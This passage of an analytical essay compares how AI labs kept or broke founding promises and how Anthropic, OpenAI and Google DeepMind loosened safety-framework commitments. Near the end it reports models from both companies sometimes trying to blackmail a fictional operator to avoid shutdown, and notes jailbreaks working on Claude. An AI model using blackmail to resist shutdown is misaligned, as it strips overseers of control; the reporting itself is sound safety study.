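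Outsiders have raised both worries. Thompson reasons that a company which wants the final say over its own AI, and thinks that only it should build the most advanced AI, in effect wants the final say over AI generally. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to the future in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where AI does everything essential and people live off the benefits. Zhou also mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by God in a box". A single slide is weak evidence of a company's policy, and Amodei's recent proposals differ from that picture. They would let in outside evaluators and give the government power to block a release. This would still be guardianship, but the state would share control, as he seems to have preferred in 2016.

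OpenAI's "wide access" needs qualifying too. The company lets very many people use its models but keeps the models closed, so the public gets a service that OpenAI can change or withdraw. It also restricts some uses, and it added extra biological safeguards two months after Anthropic did. Each company's philosophy suits its business. A company that shows ads wants as many users as possible, while one that sells to cautious businesses loses less by keeping some people out. Thompson's suspicion about convenient beliefs therefore applies to OpenAI as well.

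Of these accounts, OpenAI's leaves the most room for a lasting difference. The companies could adopt the same tests and safety framework and still disagree about who should get a dangerous capability first. Anthropic would give it to vetted partners and wait, as it did with Mythos, while OpenAI would look for a way to offer it to everyone soon. That gap should close on the structural view, as each company matches the other's releases, and on Amodei's theory, as OpenAI eventually adopts Anthropic's restrictions. If OpenAI started limiting its strongest models to a small group of approved users, that would be hard to reconcile with its own account of how the two companies differ.

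## What became of other laboratories founded to be different

People founded AI companies out of distrust of the existing ones both before and after Anthropic's founders did. DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab all began with a promise to do things differently. If labs usually break such promises, Anthropic was likely to break its own, whatever its founders intended. On the structural view, a lab should break its promise at roughly the point when it first needs more money or computing power than it can get on its own terms.

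### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, a goal that most researchers then thought eccentric. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Hassabis hoped to manage the danger of AGI by gathering the best developers in a single team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, so that there would be nobody to race against.

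*DeepMind and Google*, a magazine feature, describes an early DeepMind funding round of £2 million, of which the investor Peter Thiel put in £1.4 million. In January 2014 the founders sold the company to Google for $600 million, on the condition that Google keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and set up an ethics and safety board. According to the feature, a legal agreement gave that board control of any AGI that DeepMind might build. In 2025 Google dropped its own company-wide pledge against weapons work.

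Three years later, The Guardian found that DeepMind still would not say who sat on the board, what it discussed, or whether it had officially met. Mallaby describes one meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, where Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman were guests and listened to DeepMind's plans. Hassabis was furious when they then backed a rival, OpenAI, which ended the single team after about five years.

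DeepMind also lost some of its independence in health care. It had built an app for British hospitals, and one of them, the Royal Free, broke data protection law in handling patients' records. In 2018 an outside ethics panel told DeepMind to do more to establish its independence from Google. A few months later Google absorbed the health division. MIT Technology Review thought this weakened DeepMind's commitment to patient privacy, but DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that its contracts with them had not changed.

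DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Instead, a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

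ChatGPT's release then removed much of DeepMind's remaining distance from Google's business. Mallaby thinks AI companies had been fairly cautious about releases until then, and that the incentives for gradualism "crumbled" once consumers took to ChatGPT. According to the same review, OpenAI had hurried the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Anthropic was in fact holding Claude back, but OpenAI didn't know this, so Anthropic's restraint did not slow it down. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an effort to keep from falling behind.

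Hassabis ran the merged unit until August 2026, when he became its chairman and handed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Pichai told staff "we have to accelerate all this work", and that the change followed employee protests and several prominent departures.

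DeepMind kept its name and its interest in science. Its work on predicting the shapes of proteins won Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024. Its people also came to run Google's most important AI project, which gave them more influence over the industry than an independent DeepMind might have had. But the founders had asked for legal control over AGI, and they did not keep it.

### OpenAI before the split

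OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that their non-profit would not need to make money for anyone. They encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. But in an email to Musk a few weeks later, which OpenAI published in 2024, Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results. Musk agreed. OpenAI's later secrecy therefore contradicted its public announcement but was partly consistent with the founders' private plans.

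By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing. The founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but by OpenAI's account donors gave less than $150 million. Because of this shortfall, OpenAI created a capped-profit company in 2019, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Microsoft invested that year and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

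In 2018, OpenAI published its charter, which offered to help a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This is an unusual promise for a company, but it required nothing of OpenAI until someone else got close. OpenAI would also decide whether the other project's values were good enough, so if it distrusted all its rivals, it could keep the promise without ever helping anyone.

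In its charter, OpenAI also warned that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, which Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) treats as the start of its retreat from openness. It released the full model that November, and in September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Withholding GPT-2 was a precaution and licensing GPT-3 was a business deal, but both made OpenAI more closed. A laboratory can therefore break a founding promise out of caution. Someone who thinks powerful models are dangerous might prefer the OpenAI of 2020 to the more open one its founders had promised.

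When Amodei's group left OpenAI, the non-profit's board still controlled the company, and the charter and profit cap were still in force. OpenAI gave up the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

### xAI

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training models stronger than GPT-4. He said its aim was to understand the true nature of the universe. He argued that an AI that cared about truth and was curious about everything would be safe because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. He also made xAI a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of Anthropic's legal form.

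xAI first needed a large amount of money in 2024, when it was planning a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips. In late May it announced that it had raised $6 billion from investors. By 9 May it had given up its status as a benefit corporation, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. xAI did not announce the change at the time, and CNBC reported it from state records more than a year later.

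The dates suggest that investors influenced xAI's decision to give up its public benefit status, but investors don't generally require this, since Anthropic has raised far more money while remaining a public benefit corporation. Musk controlled xAI and could probably have kept the status if he had wanted to. This is therefore the clearest of the five cases in which a founder's preferences are a better explanation than competition.

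In March 2025 Musk merged xAI with the social network X, and in February 2026 SpaceX absorbed the combined company. By July its models were coming out under the name SpaceXAI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). The review of Mallaby's book finds Musk's old worries strange to read now that he has put his AI company inside a trillion-dollar conglomerate, and asks whether some of them were only about Google. Only Musk's control, the chatbot Grok and the language about truth remain from the original xAI.

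### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he and other directors had briefly removed Altman. In June he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. "SSI is our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap", they wrote in a statement reported in Fortune (Hetzner, 2024). The company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This promise was much stricter than Anthropic's, since Amodei always intended to sell something. Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. But the founders also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

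SSI has no income but needs a great deal of money. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that SSI had raised more than $7 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion. It also reports that Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to invest in SSI and supply chips that would increase its computing power about tenfold. In *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), Globes puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and expects SSI to return the money by buying Nvidia's processors.

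Gross left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever has softened the plan a little. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, he acknowledged in November 2025 that even a "straight shot" at superintelligence would probably involve a gradual release, so that the world could see what powerful AI was like. By August 2026, Globes was reporting that investors were thought to be pressing him for a product, and one investor said a launch was days away. No model had appeared by 25 November. FutureSearch gives a 3% chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026, and a 40% chance that it will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

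SSI has therefore kept its main promise for two and a half years. SiliconANGLE contrasts its focus on safety with its rivals' lowered standards. But SSI has published no notable models or papers, so outsiders can check that it hasn't sold anything, but not whether its research is any safer than Anthropic's.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, who took charge of safety at OpenAI when Amodei left, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Contrary Research lists its three priorities as helping people adapt AI to their own needs, building strong foundations for more capable models, and fostering a culture of open science. About 20 of her first 30 or so researchers came from OpenAI. Like Anthropic, the company is a public benefit corporation, according to the encyclopedia entry *Thinking Machines Lab*.

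Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion within months, at a valuation of $12 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the lab was in talks to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, at a valuation of at least $40 billion. The figures came from one of the lab's backers, which had been briefing its own investors.

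Murati has partly delivered on openness. In July 2026 the company released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, and let anyone download the full weights "so that people can make it their own" (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). Axios points out that this doesn't commit Murati to releasing later models the same way. A second model, Inkling 2 Small, followed on 5 November, according to Sacra. In June Murati also argued publicly that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, 2026).

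Mira Murati's startup has found it harder to keep people. In August 2025 Meta approached more than a dozen of the startup's researchers, reportedly offering one of them $1.5 billion over several years, and at first they all refused. Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that by November 2026 a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta. If resource dependence theory is right, those departures may matter as much as the terms Nvidia asks for.

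### How much five cases can show

| Lab | Founding promise | First large need | What changed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | One careful team building AGI | Sale to Google, 2014 | Lost its bid for independence, and now reports to Google's chief executive | Its name, its science and its influence inside Google |
| OpenAI, to 2020 (2015) | Non-profit, open research | Billions for computing, 2019 | Took investors, closed its best model | Control by the non-profit's board, the charter, the profit cap |
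| xAI (2023) | Truth-seeking AI in a benefit corporation | $6 billion round, 2024 | Dropped the legal form, became part of SpaceX | Musk's control and the stated aim |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | No product before safe superintelligence | Billions from investors, then Nvidia's chips in 2026 | Now expects a gradual release | Still no product |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Adaptable AI and open science | $2 billion in 2025 | Lost a third of its team | Its legal form and a model with open weights |

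Each of the three older labs gave up something its founders had presented as essential, around the time it took large sums of outside money. The two youngest, SSI and Thinking Machines, have mostly kept their promises. This pattern fits the structural view if those two haven't been under pressure for long enough. We would also see it if most organisations drift from their founding statements within ten years, whether or not they have competitors.

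Three out of three is weak evidence that most such labs break their promises. If half of them did, three in a row would do so one time in eight, and if 37% did, it would still happen about one time in 20. Those odds also assume that the cases are independent, and they are not. Musk and others started OpenAI in reaction to DeepMind and Google, and people who had helped to build or lead OpenAI started the other three labs, as well as Anthropic. Nvidia has invested in both of the youngest labs. Alphabet, Google's parent, backs SSI, so the company that OpenAI was meant to counterbalance now helps to fund OpenAI's former chief scientist.

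A laboratory can also break a promise without becoming like the others. DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI became alike in some ways, mainly in building large chatbots and keeping their best models closed, but not in who controls them. DeepMind became a division of Google, xAI became part of SpaceX, and OpenAI became a hybrid of a nonprofit and a for-profit company.

The list also leaves out labs, and the omissions bias it in both directions. Including companies like Inflection AI would make founders look less likely to keep their promises. Suleyman and Hoffman helped found it in 2022 as a public benefit corporation that would build a kinder chatbot. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff. Including EleutherAI would make founders look more likely to keep their promises. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers building open versions of models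 like GPT-3, and became a non-profit in 2023. It stayed open but never came close to the frontier. Lists like this one tend to omit labs that turn down large investments, because those labs can't afford the billions it takes to train a frontier model. We therefore can't use the list to judge how often founders in general keep their promises. It comes closer to showing how often they do so after accepting large investments, as Anthropic did.

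Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not in its purest financial interest. Axios reports that Google will invest in Discovery Loop and provide its cloud computing, so the new company will depend on its founders' former employer from the start.

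## Whether safety promises hold when rivals do not match them

An AI company gives up very little by promising to stop when its models become dangerous while that danger is years away. The three views of OpenAI and Anthropic differ on what happens when keeping the promise would mean falling behind rivals. If Amodei's theory is right, the careful company keeps its promise and others start making the same one. On the structural view, the company weakens the promise. Thompson would also expect Anthropic to weaken it, and to believe sincerely that this made the world safer.

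### The unwritten promise

Before Anthropic had any written rules, some people close to it believed it had promised not to push the frontier, meaning it would not release a model better than the best already available. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in the first funding round, took this to be a commitment. The writer Gwern Branwen talked to Amodei in late October 2022 and came away with a more detailed version, in which Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but sell access only to second-best ones, and would let someone else release a stronger model first. Critics of the company say that Nishad Singh, an executive at the crypto exchange FTX, which was also an early investor, had the same impression.

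Anthropic's early conduct fitted this. It held back the first Claude in 2022, and Claude 2, released in 2023, was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But in a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The argument broke out in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat its peers on most common tests. Critics replied that Anthropic was either exaggerating or moving ahead of its rivals after leading people to think it wouldn't. Defenders pointed out that, apart from one test of graduate-level science questions, Opus was barely better than the year-old GPT-4 and worse than a newer version of it. One Anthropic employee wrote that they had always understood the strategy as an intention to think carefully about when to release models,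 not as a promise to stay behind. Others later said that staying behind had been a priority for a while but never a policy.

Moskovitz and Gwern apparently got the same impression independently, so Amodei probably said something close to it, but nobody has produced a written commitment. Gwern also thought his version was compatible with the pitch to investors, because a company can leave newcomers far behind without releasing anything stronger than OpenAI's best.

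Anthropic's restraint ended soon after ChatGPT's release, as the structural view predicts. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic had not caused the sudden acceleration, but that once it had happened, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". Anthropic never announced a change of policy, and because it had never published the old one, it could say its policy had not changed.

### What Anthropic bound itself to do in 2023

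The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2 was at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. An ASL-3 model would either substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months, and whenever the effective computing power used to train a model had grown fourfold.

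Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build a model but did not yet have the matching safeguards. It also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause" and to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic also said in a footnote that, to avoid a race to the bottom, it would measure the danger of its models as if other companies' language models did not exist. Another company's model might pose a catastrophic risk, but that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state using AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its rules after consulting governments.

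The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake who can choose part of Anthropic's board. How strong the promise was depends on how much weight one gives to the board's power to change it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. But even before the first revision, at least one AI safety researcher had argued that the policy required a pause only until Anthropic rewrote it, and predicted that Anthropic would not in practice pause for as long as it took to develop sufficient safeguards. The researcher suggested that Anthropic present the rules as what a responsible developer would do if it could follow them and still compete.

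The basic idea came partly from outside the company. Anthropic credited Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR was promoting the idea more widely at the time, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been responding to METR as well as to Anthropic when they published similar frameworks soon afterwards.

### The first revisions

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the central commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most of the changes made the procedures more flexible. The interval between regular tests grew from three months to six, and Anthropic stopped specifying how much computing power its testers must use to draw out a model's abilities. In its log of changes, Anthropic also admitted to several small breaches of the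 first version. One set of tests wasn't designed to establish the promised safety margin, and another round finished three days late, a delay that a company wanting only to look compliant could have kept quiet about.

Several later changes removed commitments that would have been expensive or awkward to keep. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. By May, it had replaced its commitment to manage its finances for a pause with one to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses". On 14 May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, and later that month it applied ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic explained the security change by saying that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to use a jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's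 safeguards.

The most important change for this question was in a footnote. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that if a competitor passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of danger and press the US government to regulate. This reversed the 2023 footnote. The clause probably dates from October 2024, because the logged changes for the two 2025 versions don't include it.

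The policy still affected what Anthropic did. In February 2025 the safety team worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then days from release, could help people make bioweapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing a multibillion-dollar funding round. According to a profile in Bloomberg Businessweek, staff offered to finish the tests in 72 hours without sleep, and Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week they decided the model was below the threshold, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

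Amodei called the short delay "painful". The story comes largely from him, but it shows Anthropic accepting a small setback to follow its rules under pressure. He also told the magazine that "you can't really fight the market head-on".

### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026, the policy was close to requiring much more of Anthropic. On 10 February, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, the policy would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

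Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and took so long that stronger models existed by the time they finished. The second reason was that American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had reported that defending a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

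Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily. It chose instead to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels". This was more candid than quietly loosening the definitions, but Anthropic still changed the promise before its most demanding part took effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July revision still current in early December, argues that if one company paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will promote the industry-wide standards by example and by lobbying, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

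It also writes that "this situation has not yet arisen". So Anthropic withdrew the promise because of what it expected competitors to do, before a careless competitor had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up.

The gap between what Anthropic promises to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry grows with the danger. For AI that could help someone with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry-wide standard. For AI that could automate AI research, it thinks a developer should be able to make a strong argument that no state-backed thief or malicious employee, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, and better tests of Claude's behavior. These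 steps could all be useful, but Anthropic could do all of this and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

An appendix describes how its conduct will depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
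- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

This leaves out the most likely bad case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to. The second commitment follows the logic of a stag hunt, but it applies only if there is strong evidence about every rival, so a single careless or secretive company would release Anthropic from it.

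A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the overall pace of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition would not be met if progress stayed at its usual pace, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Under this definition, though, a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without triggering either of the first two commitments, the ones that can require a delay.

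Anthropic's previous policy was less strict than both sides of the argument tend to suggest. A footnote from May 2025 had already allowed the company to take competitors into account, although its own summary describes the old policy as ignoring whether they took the same precautions. The rewrite made this exception the normal rule. Nathan Calvin's charge that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop is mostly right, but Anthropic had started to qualify them before the rewrite.

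### The separate compliance framework

Anthropic complies with California's SB 53 and similar laws through its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from the RSP. It says it keeps the two separate because the RSP should cover only its most important measures against catastrophe, and because laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways.

Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answered Calvin's complaint about this document by saying Anthropic needed flexibility. Keeping the RSP separate from the SB 53 framework probably matters legally, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. Anthropic can therefore more easily change a promise that appears only in the RSP, but its more ambitious plans also have less legal force than its minimum ones.

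### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and acting autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would keep developing it only if the risk was high or lower. On paper, the framework also required OpenAI to stop if its safeguards weren't good enough.

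OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and reduced the areas to three: biological and chemical abilities, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Under the first version, a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests would have reached the critical level. OpenAI argued in 2025 that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, an argument Mowshowitz found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Anthropic had no threshold for persuasion either, on the grounds that researchers didn't yet understand the danger well enough. On persuasion, OpenAI had therefore moved towards the less demanding practice of Anthropic, supposedly the more careful company.

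OpenAI also added a clause saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", apparently than its rival's.

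Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Those reports may matter more than any change of wording, because a company can weaken its precautions without editing its policy. OpenAI issued another risk framework in November 2026, during that autumn's slowdown.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework sets "critical capability levels" and the protections that should go with them. When DeepMind revised it in February 2025, the company recommended these protections to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted something similar. In a September 2025 revision, DeepMind added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, five months after OpenAI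 dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework.

### The competitor clauses side by side

| Framework | Wording | When rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A rival's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous | The rules stay, except in an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "we may adjust our requirements" | OpenAI may relax its rules, on four conditions |
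| Anthropic, May 2025, probably since October 2024 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic may relax its rules, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its protections are effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" | DeepMind treats the protections as a task for the whole industry |
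| Anthropic, since February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | The industry-wide standards become a goal unless Anthropic has a clear lead |

By the spring of 2025 all three companies had made some allowance for careless competitors. If Anthropic's clause does date from October 2024, Anthropic was the first of the three, which counts against the common story that it drifted towards OpenAI. Where the two clauses of 2025 differ, Anthropic's is generally looser. OpenAI's applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic's could apply when a rival was about to pass a threshold. Anthropic also didn't promise to remain safer than that rival.

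OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise is weaker than it sounds. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second model with equally poor safeguards may not add much risk. Every company except the first can make this argument, and they could all be right about their own small contribution while the industry remained dangerous. Anthropic rejected this reasoning in 2023 but has allowed it since 2026, calling it marginal risk analysis. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on it. Anthropic must also state the absolute risk, compare its safeguards with competitors', and describe what it did to encourage regulation.

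The companies may have copied one another, or they may have reached the same conclusion separately, since all of them faced more competition in 2025 than in 2023. Either way, their promises have become weaker and more alike. None of the three now commits without qualification to keeping its strictest safeguards if the others don't.

### How alike are the frameworks?

METR compared twelve companies' safety policies in 2025 and found many common elements. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's counts. All twelve policies had some way of holding the company accountable. Nine had thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine had conditions for halting release, nine specified how often to run tests, and eight had conditions for halting development. Ziosi and colleagues compared the structure of the frameworks the same year as METR.

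But companies can use similar headings for different rules. Anterola and colleagues compare the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "high" level depends on what a model can do, such as carry out a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm would result. The two describe roughly the same danger, but a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching DeepMind's. OpenAI's "critical" level has no equivalent at the other two companies.

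Anthropic's safety framework has no cyber threshold. In 2025 the company listed cyberattacks as a risk it was still assessing, and in February 2026, the month it first had a Mythos-class model, it dropped the category. So the framework didn't specifically require Anthropic to hold those models back, though doing so was its most expensive known act of restraint.

Anterola and colleagues propose to make misuse thresholds comparable by expressing them as expected harm. For each attack method, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage from each success. They then subtract the harm expected without AI and adjust for how widely the company releases the model. They make a rough calculation for cyberattacks, starting from an estimate of $500 billion in annual worldwide damage, though many of the other numbers are their own assumptions. They judge the evidence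 on biological weapons too thin to set a threshold. For automated research, they propose a common measure based on the pace of AI progress.

Without something like this, a company can say it follows the same kind of framework as its rivals while setting an easier test. Anterola and colleagues worry that the rivals would then feel pressure to make their own tests easier.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that interviewed the Amodeis in 2022, has graded AI companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index since December 2024. It collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance, and plans for preventing AI from causing human extinction. The overall grade is an average on the American scale, where an A is worth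 4 points and an F nothing. The first three editions gave these grades:

| Edition | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) |
| July 2025 | 33 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C− (1.76) |
| December 2025 | 35 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |

Anthropic came first each time, but its lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.81 points to 0.36. Both companies' scores rose, and OpenAI's rose faster, which is some evidence that the two were converging upward. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind was almost the same at the end as at the beginning. Meta and xAI stayed far behind all three, with D grades in December 2025, which suggests that competition had not pushed the whole industry to one level.

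The narrowing doesn't prove that OpenAI became safer, because the indicators and some of the graders changed between editions, and either change could produce a difference of a few tenths of a point. The panel also relies heavily on what companies disclose, which favors the paper compliance that sociologists call decoupling. A company can also raise its grade by publishing a policy it already had.

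In one case, OpenAI may have influenced Anthropic. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. By March 2026, Anthropic had also published its policy on reporting breaches of the RSP and protecting employees who report them.

The index also shows that a good relative grade may mean little. In both 2025 editions, no company got more than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. All three editions came before Anthropic rewrote the RSP, so they can't show how the panel would have judged the change.

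The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral observer. In November 2026 it condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll also relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP that month. The institute's campaigning could make it too harsh on the industry, but it is a less obvious reason to favor either OpenAI or Anthropic.

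### When the two companies tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Neither company's models were clearly safer. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved at least as well as its own Claude models in most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down.

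OpenAI found that Claude was good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but that some jailbreaks worked better on it than on OpenAI's reasoning models. Claude declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke made-up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of these questions and made more mistakes.

The exercise is a small example of the scrutiny that Askell and colleagues had recommended in 2019 as a way out of a race. It took place while relations were poor. Around the same time, Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking Claude's terms of use and cut off the company's ordinary access, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. The tests covered models that were already on sale, so they could not have reassured either company about what the other was building. Anthropic would need that information before applying the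 conditional promises it made six months later.

### Flexibility or a way out

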